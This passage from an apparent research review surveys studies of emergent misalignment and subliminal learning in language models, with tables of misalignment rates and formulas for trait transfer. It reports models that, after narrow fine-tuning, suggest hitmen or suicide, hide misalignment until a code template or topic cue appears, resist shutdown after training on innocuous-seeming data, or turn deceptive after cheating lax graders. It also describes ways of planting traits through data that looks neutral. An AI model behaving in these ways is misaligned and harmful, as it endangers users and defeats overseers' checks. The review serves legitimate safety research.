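Judges can also mistake behaviour that a model learned directly from its training data for emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice may recommend a reckless investment when someone asks how to make a quick buck. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model trained on fiction that answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, which the judge marked as misaligned. When the researchers described the training data to the judge and told it to exclude such cases, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

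Jan Betley replied that the original team had checked their judge by hand on GPT-4o's answers and had told it to ignore irrelevant code. Betley also argued that miscounting matters less for showing that the effect exists than for comparing its strength between models. This defends the basic finding well, because suggesting a hitman is very different from leaving a security hole in a program, but it gives less support to precise comparisons between models or training sets.

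A further objection is that almost any odd data might have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Training on harmless toilet humour produced a rate of 4.5%. These rates are too high to ignore, and the researchers recommend comparing other results with them. But Vetter and colleagues found rates of 23% to 27% in the same model after training it on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. The two teams scored answers differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Training on an odd taste might also make an odd character more likely, so Gupta's result doesn't rule out the character explanation.

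Quick repairs may be less effective than they seem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used risky financial advice to make a model misaligned, then seemed to repair it with only 40 examples of safe advice. The repair also appeared to protect the model against further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. Other quick repairs, including OpenAI's, need the same check.

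### Repairs that leave some of the behaviour in place

A model can also pass the standard test while misbehaving on prompts that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers during fine-tuning. They then asked the model the eight questions, first in the usual way and then with an instruction to put the answer into a code template. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

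| Training | Usual questions | With the code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, only insecure code, then 10,000 helpful answers | near zero | 0.4% |

Mixing in good examples kept the misalignment from showing up on the usual questions but didn't remove it. OpenAI's finding that a mixture needed 75% bad code to cause misalignment therefore applies only to ordinary prompts. Training on helpful answers afterwards worked much better. It reduced the misalignment rate to 0.4%, compared with zero for the original model.

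The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Developers can also try to explain the bad examples during training, for instance by pairing every insecure answer with an instruction to be malicious. The model then has less reason to become malicious without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved much better when the instruction was absent, but telling it to be a "direct, honest assistant" could bring the misalignment back. As with the teaching examples, an explanation for bad work may limit where the model applies the lesson without removing it.

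### Whose character the model learned

These experiments are strong evidence that what a model learns can transfer beyond the task, because the training examples contained no hitmen or bank robberies. They are weaker evidence that demonstrators pass on their own values. GPT-4o wrote the bad car advice because researchers asked it to, and it did not normally recommend bank robbery. The model trained on that advice learned a character that the examples suggested, whether or not their writer had it. Similarly, the teaching control changed what GPT-4o learned without changing the code or who wrote it.

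A demonstrator could therefore pass on a trait they don't have. Suppose a conscientious engineer writes vulnerable programs to test a security scanner, and the developer keeps the programs but loses the instructions. A model trained on those programs would learn from what looks like someone giving users dangerous code without warning.

An experiment with numbers comes closer to showing a demonstrator pass on its own character. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 results with the instruction removed. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when questions had the same format as the lists. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often in the training data, so the demonstrator's character was partly visible in its work.

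In all of these cases, researchers chose or wrote the examples to be bad, or had a malicious character produce them. Ordinary records also contain mistakes, but they rarely contain thousands of harmful answers with no sign of an innocent reason. An occasional fault that the silent engineer doesn't mention is much weaker evidence of bad character than a planted one.

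## Whether competent, ordinary work has a similar effect

Studies of emergent misalignment usually train some comparison models on good work, which provides preliminary evidence about the effect of ordinary, competent examples. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write correct answers in the fields where its wrong answers had caused broad misalignment. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the correct answers scored about zero on the same misalignment test.

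But GPT-4o had also scored zero before this training. The test counts malicious answers, so a model that gives none can't improve its score. Tennant, Timm and colleagues had the same problem in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*. They trained a GPT model on 3,000 pieces of insecure code marked with one tag and 3,000 pieces of secure code marked with another. Putting the first tag before a general question led to misaligned answers, but the second tag didn't improve the model's answers. They suggest that earlier training had already made the model about as well behaved as their questions could measure.

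### A model with room to improve

A more informative comparison uses a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It gave misaligned answers 7.3% of the time. In about half of these, it recommended suicide to someone who had asked about an ordinary problem. The table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on different kinds of work.

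| Fine-tuning data | Written by | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3% |
| Correct car advice | a model | 0.1% |
| Correct health advice | a model | 0.0% |
| Correct code (two sets) | a model | 6.0% and 9.4% |
| Ordinary code (three sets) | people | 17.0% to 18.9% |
| Vulnerable code from public software | people | 24.9% |
| Insecure code | a model | 32.2% |
| Wrong car advice | a model | 62.6% |

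Correct advice about cars removed nearly all the misaligned answers, although it has nothing to do with suicide. Model-written code left the rate of misaligned answers roughly unchanged, and ordinary code written by people more than doubled it.

The programmers' values probably did not cause that rise. The misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, so training on human code seems to have amplified an existing fault. Wang and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

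The improvement from good advice has at least three possible explanations. Sensible advice may favour a more considerate character. It may also only resemble good answers to the test questions, many of which came from people asking for help, in which case the model would have needed to transfer little beyond the task. Or the helpful-only model may have picked up the habits of the ordinary GPT-4o, which wrote the advice and scored zero. If so, the advice passed on its writer's habits much better than model-written code seems to have done.

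### Flawed work by people who meant no harm

Most of the flawed examples in this research came from a model told to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also collected mistakes people had made: 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software, about 5,000 poor answers to maths problems, and nearly 1,900 faulty questions and answers on other subjects. They trained the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o on each set and on sound examples from similar sources.

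Misaligned answers appeared only when the model had also become somewhat incoherent. No dataset produced more than 1% misaligned answers in models that gave fewer than 5% incoherent ones. Flawed data did only slightly worse than sound data, and not consistently. The "toxic persona" feature, which is active in models trained on deliberately bad advice, was barely active here.

The misaligned answers were also milder. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model trained on harmless Python functions suggested a polite request, then a sign, and then urinating on the grass every morning "to assert dominance".

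Wang and colleagues suspected that the model handled text unlike its own poorly, so they had GPT-4o rewrite some of the human examples with as few changes as possible. For one set of ordinary code, this reduced incoherent answers from 8.1% to 3.3% and misaligned ones from 2.0% to 0.5%. For one set of maths answers, it made little difference.

This result matters for anyone training on real work, which always contains errors. It fits the view that a model responds to apparent intention, because an honest mistake is poor evidence of malice. But the vulnerable functions also appeared without their original context, and GPT-4o made up the requests they supposedly answered, so they may not have looked like a programmer's attempt to deceive a client. Wang and colleagues don't rule out a broad effect from human work that is more clearly malicious.

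### Why sabotage may teach more than competence

Bad examples appear to change a model's character much more than good ones do, which the persona formula can explain. If nearly every plausible character would write correct code, then correct code is weak evidence of which character wrote it. Sabotage is stronger evidence because few characters would write it.

Suppose a model starts with an 80% chance of writing as a decent programmer, 19% as an indifferent one and 1% as a saboteur. The first two write secure code 99% of the time, and the saboteur does so half the time. Two insecure programs raise the saboteur's probability from 1% to 96%. Ten secure programs practically rule the saboteur out, but they raise the decent programmer's probability only from 80% to 80.8%.

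Good examples have little effect here for two reasons. First, the model gave the saboteur little probability to begin with, which left little room for improvement, as Tennant and colleagues describe. Second, secure programs can't shift probability from the indifferent programmer to the decent one, because both write the same code. If lack of room were the only obstacle, any good work should improve a model that still behaves badly. But if it also matters that the examples don't distinguish the two programmers, the only work that should help is work that a better character would do differently from a worse one.

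The evidence suggests that both the model's room to improve and the kind of task matter. The helpful-only model had room to improve, and training on advice improved it while training on code did not. An adviser has more chances than a programmer to show concern for the person asking. Secure code did help when Wang and colleagues used it to repair the model trained on insecure code. That model had probably taken on the character of a saboteur, which is the one character that secure code is evidence against.

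Wang and colleagues also compared two copies of a model similar to o3-mini that learned programming by reinforcement learning. One had a grader that missed cheating, while the other had a stricter grader and hardly ever cheated. The researchers asked both copies questions that needed tools the models didn't have, and counted confident answers as deceptive. During training, the deception rate rose to 27.1% in the copy that cheated and fell to 17.3% in the other. A model may learn something about honesty from solving problems honestly when it could have cheated. However, these models learned from their own attempts, so there was no demonstrator whose honesty they could have copied.

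A weakness in the argument from lack of information is that small differences add up. If a decent programmer were just 0.1% more likely than an indifferent one to write each example, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds that their author was decent by about 400. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the argument still works only if the two programmers' code is almost perfectly indistinguishable, including its comments and error messages. A large set of ordinary records could therefore reveal more about character than any single record suggests.

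The explanation by character is disputed, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open. Also, a finding that good work doesn't change a model means little unless bad work does change it with the same amount of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that flawed data had a consistent broad effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and that the effect appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task.

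### Good examples with ethics in them

Good examples can have broad effects when they involve ethical choices. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, which they had fine-tuned to be helpful but given no safety training. It complied with 92.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

They then wrote four short constitutions, or lists of principles. Three set different standards for judging actions: their consequences, duties, and the virtues of a good character. The fourth required the assistant to serve human authority. For each constitution, a larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's answers to harmful requests. Each training set contained 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 examples of ordinary help. In the narrow versions, all 500 harmful requests came from one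 category, either harassment or illegal acts.

After this narrow training, the models complied with 9.5% to 35.8% of harmful requests in the full test. They also gave fewer harmful answers in a category that the researchers had removed from the training data. Models trained on harassment had seen nothing about chemical or biological weapons, yet their rate of harmful answers on that subject fell from 97.6% to between 31.9% and 44.3%. For models trained on illegal acts, the rate of harmful answers about misinformation fell from 90.7% to between 13.3% and 28.9%.

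A simple habit of refusing could explain much of this, since the test counts any refusal as safe. For that reason, Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks, and calculated

voice = change in agreement with the model's own outlook − average change for the other three

The table gives the results in percentage points for the narrowly trained models.

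| Constitution | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | +45.1 | +22.6 |
| Duties | +44.1 | +30.9 |
| Virtues | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| Serving human authority | +8.0 | −0.7 |

Two of the four outlooks, duty and consequences, clearly showed in the models' answers. After training on harassment, the model with the duty constitution agreed with 96% of the statements about duty and 35% of those about consequences. For the consequences model, the figures were 32% and 84%. The original model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue, which may again have left too little room for an effect to show.

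This is good evidence that examples from one category can pass on a particular ethical outlook, not just general caution. But these training examples all showed a model using stated principles to decide how to treat a harmful request. They demonstrated values, so a developer would expect them to teach ethics. The study does not show that examples of repairing software or summarising a lease would also pass on an ethical outlook.

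### Competent answers with a slant

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tests demonstrations that are closer to ordinary work. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and they didn't mention parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers, then used another model to score each copy's answers on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment.

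On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning answers moved the model 0.186 to the right on average, and the left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. The copies of the model also differed on everyday matters such as planning a holiday but hardly changed on control questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

The effect persisted with material that a company might use. With 62 practical questions about investments, sales forecasts and prices, the shifts were 0.135 to the right and 0.131 to the left. Fifty pieces of advice on hiring, performance reviews and conflicts between colleagues moved the model 0.152 to the left. The advice explained individual problems in terms of the wider system and took the affected employee's perspective.

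One set, which concerned conduct more than politics, contained 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Every claim had research behind it, but the writer chose claims that would help sell the product. Graham and colleagues then tested how firmly the model disagreed with users who described dangerous delusions. Its pushback fell from 0.74 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy had put persuading people ahead of informing them fully, and the model showed something like that priority where the stakes were much higher.

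After training on 100 accurate answers about food safety, GPT-4.1 gave more scientific answers on all 12 unrelated subjects, including parenting and hiring. However, its answers to the control questions changed more than its answers on any of these subjects, so the model may largely have learned to write more plainly.

This study has much of what the two engineers' experiment requires. Its demonstrations answer the same questions and differ in one respect, and it includes an untrained control. The pairing mattered because training on even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Comparing only the copy trained on right-leaning answers with the original model would have overstated the effect of the slant.

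The result does not prove that ordinary work passes on values. The slant was visible in the answers, since an economist who always recommends the market solution is taking a position, even in polite language. Claude also wrote both the left-leaning and right-leaning answers on instruction, so the model acquired the leanings of an assigned role, not Claude's own. The shifts were smaller in other tests. A 12-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 3 moved 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an established opinion survey, GPT-4.1's score changed from +0.05 to +0.01 after the right-leaning answers and to +0.07 after the left-leaning ones.

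Some of the transfer may involve words more than convictions. When asked to choose physical directions with no political meaning, such as which way to turn at a fork, the copies trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" and similar options 54% to 55% of the time. The original chose them 47% of the time, and the left-leaning copies 39% to 42%.

### Movement without a clear direction

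Other experiments used content with no obvious stance. The model changed in several of them, but a change counts as passing on a value only if it moves the model towards the demonstrator's priorities.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative, and asked both to rate their support for nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

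Both copies gave very different answers from the original, sometimes rating gay marriage 1 where the original rated it 9. But their answers changed in much the same way, and neither copy became clearly more liberal or conservative. In the terms of the two engineers' experiment, the effect of any such training was large and the difference between demonstrators was close to zero. Without the second copy, Terry might have mistaken the change in the first for a regional influence.

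The new answers may not have been opinions in any useful sense. When Terry asked the southern copy to explain its rating of 1 for gay marriage, one reply was that marriage equality is a basic human right. The model normally denies having personal views, but the training data had taught it to give short, definite answers. Terry suggests that this training, or a general loss of coherence, could explain the results.

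In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary language tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. They used one politically neutral and one political data set for each task. The models then took the Political Compass Test, which places people on a left–right and an authoritarian–libertarian scale by whether they agree with 62 statements.

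The share of answers that changed after fine-tuning ranged from 27% for Falcon to 60% for Mistral. Neutral data changed answers about as often as political data. For Llama, political news articles changed more answers than film reviews did (44% compared with 37%), but political conversations changed fewer than neutral ones (42% compared with 51%). The changes also had no consistent direction. In Llama, 62% of them were to the left after training on summaries of scientific papers, while 72% were to the right after training on neutral conversations.

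It's hard to believe that summarising science makes a model left-wing. Kamal and colleagues take the results as a reason to doubt the test, whose scores also depended on how they phrased the instructions. Their models did get better at the tasks they trained on, so the same doubt applies to using such a survey to study how competent work affects a model's values. Comparing scores before and after training would probably show an apparent change of values almost every time.

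Training on text in a recognisable style did shift a model in one direction on the same test. In an informal experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 passages of an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model rated almost all the passages politically neutral. After training on them, GPT-4.1 became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test. The shift was smaller when half the passages kept their original wording.

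Here the learner shifted towards the public image of a recognisable person who had not written the text. GPT-4o-mini wrote it, using ideas supplied by Wallace. A learner may therefore acquire attitudes that people associate with a writing style, whatever the writer's own values. In ordinary work, two equally conscientious engineers could affect a model differently because one writes curt notes and the other friendly ones.

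A student project instead tried to improve a model's alignment. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 6,000 bioethics questions that GPT-4o had answered according to four standard principles of medical ethics. On questions about environmental policy, the model's alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed. The training examples were again value-laden. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. Some of the gain came from correcting the original model's tendency to list pros and cons without answering the question.

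The students then used 6,000 everyday requests, such as how to quote an author in a research paper. Some copies learned from the answers that came with the requests, which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Others learned from Llama's own answers.

| Answers used for training | Alignment score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o's and Claude's | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama's own | 87.9 | 92.3 |

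Training on the stronger demonstrators' work produced only a small rise in alignment, which could be due to chance, and made the answers less coherent. Training on Llama's own work produced a larger gain. Llama can't have learned better values from itself, so the students' alignment score must partly measure something else, such as how steadily the model follows a request. The project used one tiny model and short training runs, but it shows why improvement after training on good work isn't enough evidence that a model has adopted the demonstrator's values.

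### Side effects that are hard to see in advance

Training data that look harmless can still be unsafe. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find data sets that read like normal training material but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They found 6,575 such data sets for eight behaviours. Each had about 150 examples, and many also caused the behaviour in models other than the small one used in the search.

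Ye and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the effects. Machine-learning researchers correctly predicted the behaviour in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also cites a practical case in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

A deliberate search shows that such data exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary records. Some of the search methods also began with a model instructed to have the unwanted trait, or with data designed to produce it. Still, the results mean that a developer can't conclude that a set of repair records is neutral just because experts read it and noticed nothing.

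### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compares two competent workers who behave differently and then tests how their learners behave. Graham and colleagues paired demonstrators, but these were roles that argued for different policies. Liu and colleagues paired teachers on neutral tasks, pronoun puzzles and school arithmetic, but measured survey answers rather than behavior. An experiment with the reporting and silent engineers would need paired demonstrators, neutral tasks, and tests of behavior, such as whether a learner admits to deleting the wrong file.

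The results in this section suggest some additions to that design. The starting model should point out problems unprompted perhaps 40% of the time, so that its candour could rise or fall. The researchers should train another copy on sabotaged repairs, to check that task data can have a broad effect on this model at all. A neutral editor should rewrite both engineers' notes in the same style, in case a friendly tone causes any difference in candour. The researchers should also report coherence alongside candour.

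The experiment would also need to be fairly large. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the two learners, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, would take about 1,500 test cases for each learner. Because results vary between training runs, each learner would also need to be trained several times. This is feasible, since Del Pinal and colleagues trained all their models in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Finding two demonstrators who match in skill but reliably differ in candour would be harder, as would confirming that they still differ when nobody is checking.

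The most useful comparison would be between the two sets of tickets. If the learners differed on unrelated tasks only after training on tickets with stray faults, they would have generalised from choices visible in the records. If they also differed after training on tickets where neither engineer had anything to report, the engineers' priorities must have affected the repairs themselves in some way.

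## Traits carried by data that does not show them

On most tickets, neither engineer comes across a stray fault, and their repairs look much the same. If a learner could still pick up the reporting engineer's candour from those repairs, nobody could have predicted that by reading the records. Something similar happens between language models in subliminal learning, where a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and researchers argued for much of 2026 about why it happens and how general it is.

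### Numbers from a model that loves cats

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, followed the usual procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model, in an instruction placed before the conversation, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, a teacher might reply with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. Throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
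4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

One student, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, named the cat in 87% of its answers after training on 25,800 lists. In a similar test in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the same model named the target animal only about 5% of the time before any training, averaged over four animals.

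The preference also appears when nobody asks about it. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when replying to everyday requests.

### A shared starting point

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation: if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

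The argument is short if training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each output on the number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, and one training step changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

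Here η is the step size, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer unless the trait left the number outputs unchanged.

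Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its number output is 2a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises a by 0.1, which raises its output by 0.2. A student that learns to match this output changes each weight in proportion to the weight's influence on the output, so a rises by 0.08 and b by 0.04. The student then produces the teacher's numbers exactly and has acquired 80% of the teacher's increase in liking for cats. In a different model, the liking for cats might be −b, and the same adjustment would slightly reduce it.

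A small image network behaves as the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits and also had three extra, untrained outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It became able to classify digits without training on any images of them.

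However, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that the effect does not require closely matched starting weights in this kind of network. It still occurred when they randomised the hidden layers or changed the architecture, as long as the two models' output layers were compatible.

The theory also leaves a gap, because it assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In most of the experiments, the teacher has its original weights and an extra instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an account of that case. They calculated

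v = average internal activity with "You love cats" − average internal activity with a neutral instruction

Adding v to the model's activity had much the same effect as the instruction. A teacher with v added and no instruction wrote numbers that passed on the preference. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed v, the numbers passed on almost none of it. During training, the student's own activity shifted in a direction similar to v, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference for cats.

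This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, including frogs and rabbits, adding v did not make Qwen name the animal, and no student acquired the preference. But Feng and colleagues later changed the training settings and got preferences for frogs and rabbits to transfer strongly in the same model. So a trait's failure to transfer in one set-up is weak evidence that it can't transfer.

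### Many weak correlations

Another explanation starts from the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose that a model's probabilities have a simple approximate structure:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here s is an instruction, p a prompt and r a response. The function φ turns the instruction into a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and ψ does the same for the prompt and response together. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the log probability. Each training example then has a score for any trait that an instruction can describe:

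score = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

The score is positive if the instruction "You love owls" makes the response more likely. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes with the same title that fine-tuning moves the model in a direction set by the sum of its examples, so thousands of examples with small positive scores can together have a large effect.

Each list can be scored by the natural log of how many times as likely it is with the owl-loving instruction as without it. The teacher's lists must score above zero on average, because it drew them from the probabilities that the instruction produced. If the average score is just 0.01, the scores of 10,000 lists add up to 100, so the whole set is about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely with the instruction as without it, even though no single list would look unusual.

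For four animals, Hu and colleagues found that the model's average loss on the teacher's numbers was 0.410 with the teacher's instruction and 0.516 with Qwen's default one. They also proved that no other instruction would fit unlimited, unfiltered data better than the teacher's. Their method of searching for an instruction that makes the data likely produced one naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on some data sets from which students had learned no preference, so the trait was in that data and training had failed to transfer it.

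The log-linear account also predicts that data can pass on a trait even if nobody created the data with that trait in mind. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, scored each answer for a chosen instruction, and kept the pairs in which the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's by the most. A student trained on these pairs answered in Spanish, although the original data contained no Spanish. Feng and colleagues used the same method to give a model a liking for owls with pairs selected from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

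### Frequencies and related numbers

These accounts do not identify which features of the numbers matter. Tang and colleagues tested the simplest possibility, that what matters is how often the teacher uses each number. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order and no connection with the prompts.

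In Pythia, a family of small open models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, depending on the animal and the model, but in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect. The importance of frequency therefore seems to vary between models.

Certain numbers may pass on a preference for an animal because the model associates them with that animal. Blank and colleagues describe a proposal by Zur and colleagues that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of particular unrelated tokens, so learning those tokens makes "owl" more likely in turn. But when Schrodi and colleagues removed such tokens from the training data, the preference still transferred. They traced the transfer to the relatively few positions where teacher models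 with different preferences would have produced different numbers. Blank and colleagues add that a student model that had only learned to produce the word "cat" more often should sometimes name the cat as its least favourite animal, which their students never did.

### How far traits pass between different models

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. They trained many students under different settings, and trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students became more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students. "Starting weights" means the weights before pretraining.

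| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
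| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can transfer between different models, but the effect is usually tiny. The medians overstate it because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. A few runs showed large rises, up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that differed in both respects, but the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

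Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

Two kinds of training pass traits between models more easily, but in both the trait may be partly visible. In the first, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this method transferred traits in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for identical ones. But those probabilities include animal names even when the text doesn't. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens and excluded animal names, almost nothing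 passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model that favored Catholicism answered everyday requests in ordinary language. Student models from other families picked up the preference even after a filter had removed references to it. Feng and colleagues later searched the filtered answers and found a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment" in about one in 200. When they generated new answers and filtered them with a stricter judge, students trained on those answers named Catholicism about half as often. Some of the signal that had seemed hidden was therefore probably readable, though faint.

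### The dispute over adapters

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with low-rank adapters, a cheap method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. For each table of weights W₀, the adapter learns two much smaller tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the change. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while its rank-8 adapter has 65,536.

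*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that LoRA creates the effect. In its experiments on Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both transferred less at higher ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

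Nief and colleagues showed that the effect could also depend on wording. They fine-tuned a student with Qwen's default instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when given that instruction, and in 12.9% without it. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

Feng and colleagues point out that Nief's team used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, although smaller adapters need larger steps. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. With 25,800 lists, full fine-tuning produced the answer "cat" 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 adapter. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small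 set many times was a poor substitute for new lists.

Other evidence counts against the artefact claim. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference by adding a trained vector to its internal activity. Feng and colleagues report that, with this method, full fine-tuning transferred the preference with only 10,000 lists.

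Feng and colleagues suggest that a liking for cats is a simple change that explains a little of every list, whereas a student with more freedom can memorise each list separately. In support, a rank-128 adapter learned no preference from 10,000 lists until they penalised large weights; it then named the cat 78% of the time. Adapters are therefore not necessary, but they greatly reduce the data needed. A developer can't judge the risk from the data alone, since the same lists may change one student and barely affect another.

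### Neighbouring traits and learned abilities

The student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 traits from a category, such as colours or animals, and measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 changed:

gain = average of log(probability after training / probability before training)

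A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of them a closely related trait did. The teachers' outputs included numbers, solutions to school maths problems and Python code completions. Even when ordinary work carries a trait, the learner may acquire only a rough version of it.

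The strength of the preference a teacher shows also does not always predict how much of it students acquire. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents about loving bears. Rewriting the statements of preference in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced how much of it students acquired.

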